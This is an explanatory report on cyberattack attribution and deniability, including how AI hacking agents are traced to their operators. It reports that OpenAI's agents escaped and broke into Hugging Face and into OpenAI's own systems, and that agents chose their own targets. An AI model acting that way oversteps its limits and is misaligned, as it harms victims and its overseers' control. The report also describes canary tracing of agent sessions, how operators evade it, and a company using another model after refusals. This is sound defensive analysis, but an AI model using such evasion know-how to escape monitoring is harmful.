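An intelligence agency inside the attacker's network may see the order to attack, which the other kinds of evidence almost never reveal. After North Korean hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computers in 2014, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. But attackers who discover the surveillance can stage conversations to mislead the agency. An agency that publishes what it saw may also lose its access. The FBI's public case against North Korea relied on similarities in code and servers, which some outside researchers found unconvincing.

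### Do the worst attacks leave the best evidence?

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. They argue that its quality depends on the investigators' skill and resources, the time they have and the attacker's sophistication, and that governments spend more on it when more is at stake. In their view, only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence.

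Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attacks on more valuable targets take more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to slip up. The victim is also more willing to investigate and retaliate. Lindsay uses a formal model to explain why there are so many minor anonymous attacks and so few serious ones, and concludes that deterrence works where states need it most. Stuxnet fits the argument because its makers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some centrifuges to test it on, which left very few suspects.

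The argument is weaker when little effort can cause great damage. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to measure the size of the internet, but a bug made it disable many computers. An AI agent that made destructive intrusions easy would further weaken the link between effort and damage. A cabinet under pressure after a grave attack may also have to decide how to respond before the investigators finish.

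Rid and Buchanan add that "adversaries reliably make mistakes". They acknowledge that the most convincing published evidence mostly came from such mistakes. Their sample therefore consists largely of hackers who made mistakes, and would leave out any who did not.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Games. North Korea was an obvious suspect, and the malware seemed to confirm the suspicion because its file-wiping routine resembled one used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

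A better clue was the program's "Rich header", a little-known record that Microsoft's programming tools insert into the software they build. It lists the tools used and the number of components that went into the program. Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, reported that the header was identical to one in a known Lazarus program.

Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the program itself. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, a toolkit from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998, and its start-up code could only have come from the 2010 version of the toolkit. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The researchers also found another version of the malware, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack, with a header that looked genuine. They inferred that the attackers had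 been in a hurry and forgotten to fake it.

Before this check, the header had a very high likelihood ratio because two unrelated teams were very unlikely to produce the same header by chance. Afterwards the ratio was close to 1, because anyone with a copy of the Lazarus program could have planted it. The check removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the attacker. The forgery failed because the forgers had changed only the header, which did not match the rest of the program.

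The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018) quotes Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk as saying, "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible." Yet anonymous American officials had already told The Washington Post, about two weeks after the Olympics hack, that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the GRU in October 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses two named officers of writing parts of the malware. Russia has repeatedly denied the allegations.

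Kaspersky also had some evidence pointing to Russia. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* notes that the attackers used the privacy service NordVPN and a hosting company that accepts bitcoin, as a Russian-speaking group called Sofacy had. The evidence was weak because NordVPN has millions of customers. It also pointed to the wrong team, since Western governments connect Sofacy with a different GRU unit from the one they blame for the Olympics attack.

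### Turla and the Iranian hackers

Turla, a long-running espionage group, used another group's real tools, so it did not need to forge anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA attributes Turla to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned about two of the programs Turla used, Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019, the British agency and the NSA (2019) updated those warnings to say that the programs were very likely Iranian and that their makers almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

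Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' computers. It took lists of their victims, passwords, the code needed to build their tools, and recordings of what they typed. It also used one of their control panels to make victims' computers download Turla's software. An investigator examining one of those computers would have found a genuine Iranian program receiving instructions from a genuine Iranian server, and could easily have blamed Iran for a Russian intrusion.

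The two agencies told the groups apart by comparing many victims. On some machines, the program had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers and later contacted from an address associated with Turla. Turla had also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries for another Iranian backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. A single victim could not have seen this pattern. If the Iranians had been lending Turla their tools, Turla probably would not have needed to search for them, so the scanning suggests theft rather than cooperation.

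According to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), Turla had used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. Microsoft thinks Turla did this purely for espionage. If so, misattribution was a side effect, and investigators cannot avoid it merely by asking who would want to frame Iran.

### From attack to accusation

The time between an attack and an official accusation varies widely:

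| Operation | Attack or discovery | Public attribution | Interval | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014: the FBI names North Korea | 25 days | US sanctions in January 2015, charges in September 2018 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018: Britain and the US name Russia's military | 233 days | US sanctions in March 2018, EU sanctions in July 2020, US charges in October 2020 |
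| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021: the US names Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 days | US sanctions and the expulsion of ten Russian diplomats |
| Polish energy companies | 29 December 2025 | 15 January 2026: the prime minister points to groups linked to Russian intelligence | 17 days | The prime minister presses for a stricter cybersecurity law |

These intervals depend on whose accusation counts and when the clock starts. NotPetya, destructive malware aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but the 233-day interval runs until Ukraine's allies publicly agreed. In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network software. The updates began reaching customers in March 2020, nine months before anyone announced the discovery. By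 early January 2021, American agencies had already called the operation "likely Russian in origin".

The Polish case shows how an accusation can come before the details are settled. The attackers damaged equipment at wind and solar farms and tried to wipe computers at a large heat and power plant, but did not cause a blackout. The security firm ESET compared the malware with earlier samples and attributed the attack, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, examined the servers and routers involved and found a close match with a group that American authorities tie to the FSB. The two analyses linked the attack to different Russian agencies, which was enough for the prime minister to blame Russia.

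### Naming as a policy choice

Britain's record suggests that governments do not always name attackers as soon as they have the evidence, and that delays reflect more than the difficulty of each case. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) lists operations by one GRU unit and when Britain exposed them. Britain took about four months to expose an attack on Georgian websites in October 2019, a year for the BadRabbit ransomware of 2017, and more than four years for a blackout in Ukraine in December 2015. It announced the Georgian and Ukrainian findings in the same month, February 2020.

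*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) sets out what a government may hope to gain from naming an attacker. It may want to establish what behaviour is unacceptable, deter the attacker, disrupt its work by exposing its tools, prompt potential victims to fix their systems, build a common position with allies, or show that its own intelligence agencies are competent. Whether it should go ahead depends on the intelligence it has and could lose, the severity of the incident, its relations with the accused and with allies, and what further action it can take.

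The intelligence question includes how closely a state was involved. Egloff and Smeets use a scale by the policy analyst Jason Healey. At one end is a government that helps to stop hackers on its territory, and at the other is one that combines hired hackers with its own forces. Between them are governments that ignore, encourage or order the hackers. The scale also covers official hackers who are out of their government's control. A government that can prove only that the attack came from Russian soil has a much weaker case than one that can prove the Russian state ordered it.

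The severity of a cyber operation can be a reason not to name the attacker, as well as a reason to do so. Egloff and Smeets point out that if Islamic State briefly knocked a British government website offline, accusing the group would not shame it and might make it look more dangerous than it is.

In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in The Hague in a car full of hacking equipment, parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Netherlands expelled them but waited until October to tell the public, when it presented their passports, pictures of their equipment and a taxi receipt for a ride from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. Nothing had leaked before then, so it could coordinate the announcement with Britain. Because it had caught the men in person, it could show this evidence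 without revealing a secret source, which would have been much harder if it had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU.

Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that exposure "unequivocally failed" to deter similar behaviour but did interrupt the groups' work. Rid and Buchanan report that after the security firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after the report. Such interruptions are useful to defenders, but a government probably won't deter the next attack by naming the attacker.

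Public attribution of cyber operations went from incredibly rare to regular in five years, according to Egloff (2019) in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia*. Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, points out that Russia and China now make accusations of their own. Rupp argues that governments should explain and justify their accusations, which seems right, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell a well-founded accusation from a convenient one.

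### How often states hit back

Most recorded cyber operations do not lead to a visible counterattack. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) examined 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases (33%), the victim responded with its own cyber operation within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly overloading it.

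Armed responses to cyber operations are much rarer. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) studied 1,841 cyberattacks in the Ukraine conflict from 2014 to 2016 and found that they had little or no effect on violence on the ground. Because that war was already under way, the finding is weak evidence about whether a cyberattack could start one.

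The 33% figure could be too high, because rival states hack each other constantly and some of the 89 operations would probably have happened anyway. It could also be too low, because states can retaliate in secret. Three days after the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, North Korea's internet connection failed for more than nine hours. President Obama had promised a proportional response, but the White House never confirmed that the outage was that response. If a quarter of the 183 operations with no recorded cyber response had received a secret one, the true rate would be about 50%.

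A larger problem for studying unknown operators is that such a dataset leaves out attacks that nobody ever traced. Researchers can record an operation between two rival states only if somebody has identified both of them. The 272 cases therefore show only how governments behaved towards attackers whom someone eventually identified.

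## How an AI agent is traced to its operator

An AI agent leaves traces on the victim's network, as a human hacker does, and often leaves more with the company that runs its model. Most agents consist of a model and a framework, the software that connects the model to tools. At each step, the framework sends the model the operator's instructions, a record of the agent's actions, and whatever the agent has just read on the victim's machine. The model returns the next action. If the model runs on a provider's computers, all of this passes through the provider.

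A provider that keeps these exchanges has the operator's instructions and the resulting actions in one record. Investigators of ordinary malware almost never find the two together. But the provider may not notice the attack, and a victim who does doesn't know which provider to ask.

### What an agent leaves behind

Several parties hold pieces of the evidence, and some of it disappears if the operator runs the model privately:

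| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | If the operator runs the model privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and replies | Model provider | The task and each step the agent took | Exists only on the operator's machines, if at all |
| Account and payment records | Model provider | Who opened or paid for the account | Does not exist |
| Server rental records | Hosting companies | Who rented the machines and where they connected from | Still exists, unless the operator owns the machines |
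| The agent's notes and logs | The operator, or the owner of a server the agent used | The task, the tools and sometimes the operator's habits | Still exists until someone deletes it |
| Style of the agent's text and code | Victim | At best, which model it was | Still exists, but may point to a model anyone can download |

An operator can run an open-weight model privately because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Many users instead pay a company to run the model for them. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent used the open-weight model DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own online service. A foreign investigator would have needed help from DeepSeek, a company in China, to see the hacker's account. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so an investigator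 who correctly identifies the model may still have many providers to approach.

Running a large model privately takes expensive processors. A small group would probably have to rent them, which creates records at the rental company, but a government can buy its own. Private models therefore best protect well-funded sponsors from being traced, and the identity of those sponsors matters most to a state considering retaliation.

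*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) argues that even malicious operators tend to use hosted models, because these are easier to set up and more capable. Its examples include a lone operator who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into several Mexican government bodies. That case also shows that an attack on a government need not come from another government. But providers can detect only what runs on their own machines, so known cases will overrepresent hosted models.

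### From an account to a person

The person who uses an account may not be the person who opened it. The hacker in Unit 42's case reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools through a proxy, a service that forwards requests and makes their source harder to trace. The hacker also changed settings on both tools to limit what they stored or reported. These changes did not affect the records in OpenAI's safety systems. Before Unit 42 contacted OpenAI, the company had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

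Unit 42 located the hacker by more ordinary means, including a public project the hacker maintained on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project collected news of software flaws. Partly on this basis, Unit 42 describes the hacker as an opportunist based in Zhuhai, China. It does not mention any link to a government.

An attacker can also use a stolen access key to run their own agent, in which case the provider's records would lead to the victim of the theft. Krebs (2026), a security journalist, relays a warning from the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Some users had left its control panel open to the internet, where anyone could read the agent's passwords and access keys.

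### Why models and frameworks are weak clues

Researchers can sometimes recognise a model from its answers to chosen questions. Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the text a model writes. Chocron and colleagues point out that neither method shows which account used the model, and that paraphrasing the text with a second model can destroy common watermarks.

Identifying a popular model hardly narrows the list of suspects. Suppose that a state's hackers use a certain open-weight model in 50% of their operations, and that other hackers use it in 40% of theirs. Identifying the model then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises a 20% probability that the state's hackers are responsible to about 24%. The model's country of origin is also a poor guide to who is using it. Hugging Face analysed the attack on its own systems with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model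 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after American models refused much of the work.

Shared frameworks cause the same problem, because one framework may have many thousands of unconnected users. Hermes, an open-source framework released in February 2026, appears in Unit 42's case and in the intrusions in Thailand and Taiwan described below. By July more than 140,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it. The security firm Hunt.io searched its own data for Hermes control panels exposed to the internet and found about 5,900 records from one month. Hermes also gives its output folders and files standard names, so two servers with matching folder and file names may have nothing else in common.

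Besides hiding a human team's working hours, an agent may choose its own targets, and those targets are poor evidence of what its sponsor wanted. In Unit 42's case, the agent gave up on one type of software when its attempts failed, researched alternatives and moved on to another. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the initial task.

Better clues come from what an operator adds to public software, such as custom malware, scripts written for one victim, or unusual server configurations.

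### Four intrusions

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how differently an investigation can end:

| Intrusion | How the main evidence came to light | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | The model's provider detected the activity | A group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 | The Chinese state, according to Anthropic |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | The operator found the victim's credentials among its own agents' files | OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI |
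| Thailand's finance ministry (July 2026) | The operator left a server open to the internet | Unknown | None named |
| Taiwan's government (July 2026) | A security firm recovered the agents' files | Unknown | None named |

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its Claude models against about 30 targets, with little human involvement. Two months later it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). Because Anthropic ran the model, it could investigate from the operator's side without waiting for a victim to report an attack.

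The link between the accounts and the Chinese state is harder to assess. A spy agency is unlikely to open an account in its own name, so Anthropic presumably also relied on other evidence, such as the choice of targets. Outsiders cannot examine the private account records. Chocron and colleagues describe the group as "suspected" to be state-sponsored, which seems the safer wording.

### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

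Hugging Face had unusually good evidence but still could not name the agent's operator. While its staff were stopping the intrusion, they recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside server that the agent had used as a base. They matched these with the company's records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took between 9 and 13 July, according to a technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that the agent seemed to be built on a framework for security research, but it could not say whether the model was hosted or private. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

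OpenAI did not yet know that its escaped agents were responsible. The technical report by OpenAI describes how the two companies made the connection:

- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unexpected behaviour by its own models. It saw no link to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It had also come across the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

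Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible. The company told the public the next day.

The server name would not necessarily have solved the case earlier, because an attacker's files often contain the names of other victims. An investigator could reasonably have concluded that the same attacker had broken into OpenAI. That conclusion would have been partly correct, since the agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems.

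The logs also contained evidence about motive. Hugging Face matched some of the recorded actions to answers submitted in a test of hacking skill, which suggests that the intrusion was part of the test rather than espionage. But Hugging Face published this on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed to the analysis. It is therefore unclear whether Hugging Face would have worked out the motive alone.

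The companies solved the case because the operator wanted to help. A hostile operator would not have asked the victim to replace stolen credentials. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He is probably right that an American victim would have been slower to believe a Chinese company that said the attack was an accident, even with the same logs.

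### The open server in the Thai case

Hunt.io could see what an AI agent was doing inside Thailand's Ministry of Finance without a provider's help, because someone had left three folders open to the internet on a server in Hong Kong. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) reports that Hunt.io copied 585 files from the folders between 9 and 13 July. The files included stolen credentials, scripts written for the ministry's systems, and logs of a Hermes agent exploring the ministry's network with requests for human approval switched off. The researchers found no evidence that any data had left the ministry.

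The files identified the target and the agent framework but not the operator. One settings file recorded that someone had logged in to the server from an address belonging to another hosting company in Hong Kong. The server also used unusual security certificates, the digital documents that identify a server, and the researchers found similar ones on two more machines, in Malaysia and Hong Kong. They did not identify a person behind any of these servers, though the companies that rented them out may know who paid.

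A password on the agent's control panel included the Chinese word for "thunder god", and the operator had a key for FOFA, a Chinese service for finding machines connected to the internet. The server had also once controlled ShadowPad, a type of malware associated with Chinese espionage groups. From these clues and the location of the servers, Hunt.io and Diachenko concluded with low to medium confidence that the operator spoke Chinese or knew the language very well.

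Even this cautious conclusion may give the server's history too much weight. The researchers say that a certificate from the ShadowPad period is unrelated to the attack on the ministry, and a rented server can change hands. The other clues would fit many people, so they can't distinguish a spy agency from an opportunist. The hacker from Zhuhai also spoke Chinese, used Hermes and FOFA, and attacked a government body in Malaysia, but that hacker's agent mostly targeted systems inside China.

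The finance ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, although Hunt.io told the national computer emergency response team about it on 15 July.

### The language clue in the Taiwan case

The Israeli security firm Dream recovered even more material from an intrusion into an Asian government's systems. Dream did not name the country, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that Dream obtained 1,395 files that the attackers' agents had produced over about four days. The agents, up to eight working at once, compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to other organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy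 companies.

Dream's main evidence about the operator was language. Internal status reports used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, while analysis of the target used the traditional characters standard in Taiwan, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* rightly objects that only the simplified characters are evidence about the attacker. Files about Taiwan's government would contain traditional characters no matter who stole them.

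Agents also make language easier to fake. A foreign team that wanted to leave convincing working notes in Chinese once needed people who could write them, but now it can tell its agent to write in Chinese. Suppose that a Chinese-speaking operator would leave such notes 80% of the time and any other operator 4% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If easier faking raises the second figure to 20%, the ratio falls to 4. Investigators should therefore give the notes in Taiwan less weight than they would have given similar notes written by people, though this doesn't mean that anyone planted them.

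Taiwan had reason to suspect China before anyone read the files. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025. Even if that count is inflated, the prior odds that China was responsible are high, but they would be just as high if a third country had copied Chinese methods.

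Dream did not link the operation to any state or known group, but CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* refers to "suspected Chinese hackers". Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August and said that it had fully investigated the source, which was overseas. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry did not disclose where. The ministry may therefore know more than it has made public. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so Dream's analysis is hard to check.

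Dream called the attack near-autonomous, while the ministry described a mix of manual hacking and agents. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by Blanchard and Satter, argued that somebody must at least have chosen the target and set the objective. If people also did some of the hacking, their connections to the attacking machines could give investigators another lead.

### When operators expose their own files

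Other operators have been just as careless. Trend Micro, a security company, found an open server containing an attacker's conversations with an agent, which described intrusions into six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself caused the leak. While following a command from the hacker, it shared files from the hacker's home folder instead of a separate one, exposing access keys, lists of targets and its own logs to the internet.

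Unit 42 argues, plausibly, that agents create new risks of exposure for the people who use them. An agent writes down much of what a human hacker would keep in their head, and it can publish those notes by mistake. But these cases, like the best published evidence on human hackers, come from operators who made mistakes, and such operators can learn to secure their servers.

### Searching a provider's logs for a planted mark

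Chocron and colleagues propose a more systematic way to connect a victim's evidence with a provider's. They think existing methods are good enough for individual incidents and that the main problem is the number of future incidents. This may overrate existing methods, since none of the victims in the four cases has publicly named the operator through its own investigation.

Their method has four steps:

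1. An authorised body, such as a police unit, places distinctive content where the agent will read it.
2. The agent passes this content to its model, so it enters the provider's logs.
3. The authorised body gives each provider a description of the content and the short period in which the agent read it.
4. Each provider searches its own logs for matching sessions, meaning continuous runs of an agent, and looks up the accounts behind them.

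The provider can then suspend an account or, under legal process, identify its holder. This requires neither the operator's cooperation nor agents that carry identification.

The planted content is called a canary, and the simplest kind is a random reference code. A long code almost never occurs by chance, so an exact match is extremely strong evidence. In the researchers' tests, a search recovered every code planted in conversations and hacking exercises when the operator didn't filter what the agent read. But an operator who expects a canary can have another program rewrite all incoming text before the model receives it, which may remove the code.

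For such operators, the researchers use features that remain after rewriting, such as a caller's mood or the subject of a web page. A single feature is too common to identify a session, so the authorised body secretly draws *k* features from a list of *n*. The provider reports any session in which a classifier, a program trained to recognise the features, finds at least *m* of the *k* drawn. The operator may know the whole list but not which features were drawn. To be certain of avoiding a match, the operator has to remove at least *n* − *m* + 1 features from the list, which is 28 if *n* is 30 and *m* is 3. The agent needs much of this information to do its task, so removing it should make the agent less effective.

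The researchers tested this with five planted features in each session:

| Type of session | Found when the operator does nothing | Found after general rewriting | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed features | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

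Features are much harder to remove from web pages than from conversations, because web pages repeat the same information in many places. Planting nine features in conversations instead of five made them much harder to remove. With nine, 84.7% of marked conversations were still detectable after targeted rewriting, which also made messages about twice as long and lost 28% of the names in them. In separate hacking tests with six planted features, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

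False matches are a more serious weakness than they appear from the table. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search period, a 1.5% error rate produces about 150 innocent matches. At a stricter setting, the method found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others, or about 20 in 10,000. That gives a likelihood ratio of 395, but the prior odds for any one conversation are only 1 to 9,999, so the probability that a given match is the right one is about 4%.

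A second search with newly drawn features would help. If the errors in the two searches were independent, a conversation that matched both times would have about a 94% chance of being the right one. But the right conversation would match both times only 62% of the time. Some accounts may also match repeatedly because their ordinary conversations contain many of the listed features. The researchers treat a match as a lead for someone to review.

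Their tests are preliminary. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers did not test the method on a real provider's logs. The false-match rate for hacking came from just 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

Planting a canary also requires that the agent still be running. The agent at Hugging Face had stopped by 13 July, three days before the company's announcement. But any long, unique string that an agent has already read can serve as a canary if the provider has kept its logs. After an attack, a victim could send the provider an unusual file name or a stolen access key. OpenAI and Hugging Face did much the same by accident when they compared credentials.

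The method does not cover private models, and it requires honest cooperation from the provider. A government could run its agents on its own machines or with a provider that would refuse foreign requests. A failed search would be informative only if most other providers had taken part. If the search would find 79% of agents on hosted models and none on private ones, it would be about five times as likely to find nothing when the model was private. Even then, the operator would not necessarily be a government, since an enthusiast can run a small model at home.

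## Why states hide their role and why victims sometimes keep quiet

Tracing sometimes fails because the sponsor has worked to prevent it. A government that hires criminals to break into a network gives up some control over the operation in return for plausible deniability, which means it can deny the act without anyone proving that it lied. The United States adopted plausible deniability as policy in 1948, when the National Security Council wanted covert operations planned so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for them (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018, *Grey is the new black*).

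Cormac and Aldrich argue that such denials were often implausible even during the Cold War. Some "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 members. President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's covert operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen. Governments still issued denials that their targets did not believe, so a denial must have uses besides fooling the target.

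### What a sponsor gains

The most obvious reason for a state to hide its role is to avoid retaliation. A victim that is unsure who attacked it may hit the wrong party, and even if it is sure, it may fail to convince anyone else. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, which is the victim's doubt about who attacked it, from deniability, which is the political room the attacker has left itself to say that it didn't. In 2014 hardly anyone doubted that the soldiers without insignia in Ukraine were Russian, but Moscow denied it until the operation was over.

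A denial also helps allied governments that would rather not take sides, because they don't have to defend an act the sponsor says it did not commit. It may reduce what the political scientist Michael Poznansky, interviewed in the Cato Institute's *Covert action international law*, calls "hypocrisy costs", the consequences a state faces for openly breaking the rule against intervening in other countries' affairs. Leaders who are more willing to fight than their voters are can use denial to hide the fighting from them.

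A sponsor can achieve some aims without anyone knowing who it is. A radar that switches on to track an unmarked drone reveals its position, whoever the victim blames. Edwards and colleagues attribute two such aims to Russia, this kind of probing and exposing disagreements inside NATO. Cormac and Aldrich think unacknowledged acts suit the second aim well because NATO is slow to decide. NATO also acts by consensus, so the sponsor needs only a few members to prefer waiting for proof, even if it can't persuade all 32 of its innocence.

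### Why an anonymous attack is a poor threat

To coerce another government, a state has to make clear what it wants and that the harm will stop if the other government complies. An anonymous attacker can't easily do either. Suppose a drone closes an airport and nobody explains why. The victim could stop sending weapons to Ukraine, release a seized tanker or drop a sanctions proposal, but it couldn't ask anyone whether that was enough.

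Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, found that people are less willing to meet an attacker's demands when nobody has claimed the attack. In their experiment, respondents in the United States read that Russia had warned NATO against arming Ukraine, and that an explosion had then struck a NATO base in Poland that handled the weapons. They also read that intelligence agencies considered Russia the likely culprit. Respondents could therefore guess whose demand they were supposed to meet, so not knowing the demand cannot fully explain their reluctance. Perhaps people think an attacker that won't admit to one explosion is less likely to risk a bigger one, but this is a guess.

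### How to be suspected but not proved guilty

Sponsors try to solve this problem by letting some people suspect them while others remain in doubt. Who should suspect them depends on the aim:

| Sponsor's aim | Who should suspect the sponsor | Who should remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Test defences or steal information | Nobody | Everybody |
| Make a government change its policy | That government | Its allies and its public |
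| Divide an alliance | Some members | Other members |
| Reassure a friendly force | That force | Governments that might retaliate |

*Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) describes the second of these aims. The sponsor carries out a deniable attack that the target can recognise as a warning. The target can then quietly change its behaviour, and because nobody made a public demand, it never has to admit that it gave in. Troitskiy's examples include the sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic. But if the victim thinks a broken cable was an accident, it receives no warning. Britain had a similar problem in the 1960s, when its special forces raided Indonesian positions. Cormac and Aldrich report that communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not deter it as intended.

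A sponsor can also encourage suspicion by refusing to deny an accusation. In 1980 Britain was doing less in Afghanistan than it hinted, but the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, would not deny that MI6 was sending arms there, because a denial would have reduced the pressure on the Soviet Union to seek a political settlement.

Brown and Fazal argue in *#SorryNotSorry* that states accused of a cyber operation usually refuse to comment or issue a "non-denial denial", a statement that sounds like a denial but leaves the question open. The accused state avoids the provocation of a confession but remains a suspect. Even an innocent state could benefit if its rivals come to overestimate what it can do.

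Refusing to comment works only if the state also refuses when it is innocent, because otherwise its silence suggests guilt. Tony Blair joked about this difficulty in 2006 when journalists asked about MI6's activities in Moscow, saying, "We never comment on intelligence matters, except when we want to, obviously." Russia is at least a partial exception to Brown and Fazal's pattern, since it flatly denied hacking the Winter Olympics.

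It is less clear how the victim and its allies can look at the same evidence and disagree about who did it. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) investigate this puzzle in *Can you have it both ways*. *Denying the Obvious*, an article about denials that contradict public evidence, suggests that one reason may be that third countries reject the evidence to avoid being drawn into the dispute. If so, a sponsor could divide an alliance even with a weak lie, as long as reluctant members can use it as an excuse to reject the evidence.

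### Protecting the leader rather than the state

Poznansky distinguishes two kinds of plausible deniability. One protects the state from other governments, and the other protects its leader from blame at home. One can exist without the other. In 1987 President Reagan's former national security adviser, John Poindexter, testified to Congress that he had deliberately not told Reagan that money from secret arms sales to Iran was going to rebels in Nicaragua. By then the United States could no longer deny the transfers, but Reagan could still deny having known about them.

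A sponsoring government may be trying to protect only its leader. If it can no longer deny that its officers were involved, it may say they acted without permission. Investigators who have identified the operator must then find out who approved the operation, and staff may have made sure that the approval was never written down.

### Does denial reduce retaliation?

The experiments on this disagree. *Denying the Obvious* reports three, with a total of 1,923 Americans. Participants read that Iran or Qatar had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two. In every version, independent observers identified the attacker, which either claimed or denied responsibility. Participants wanted a less severe response when the attacker denied responsibility. Some became less sure who had done it, and some thought America's reputation was less at stake.

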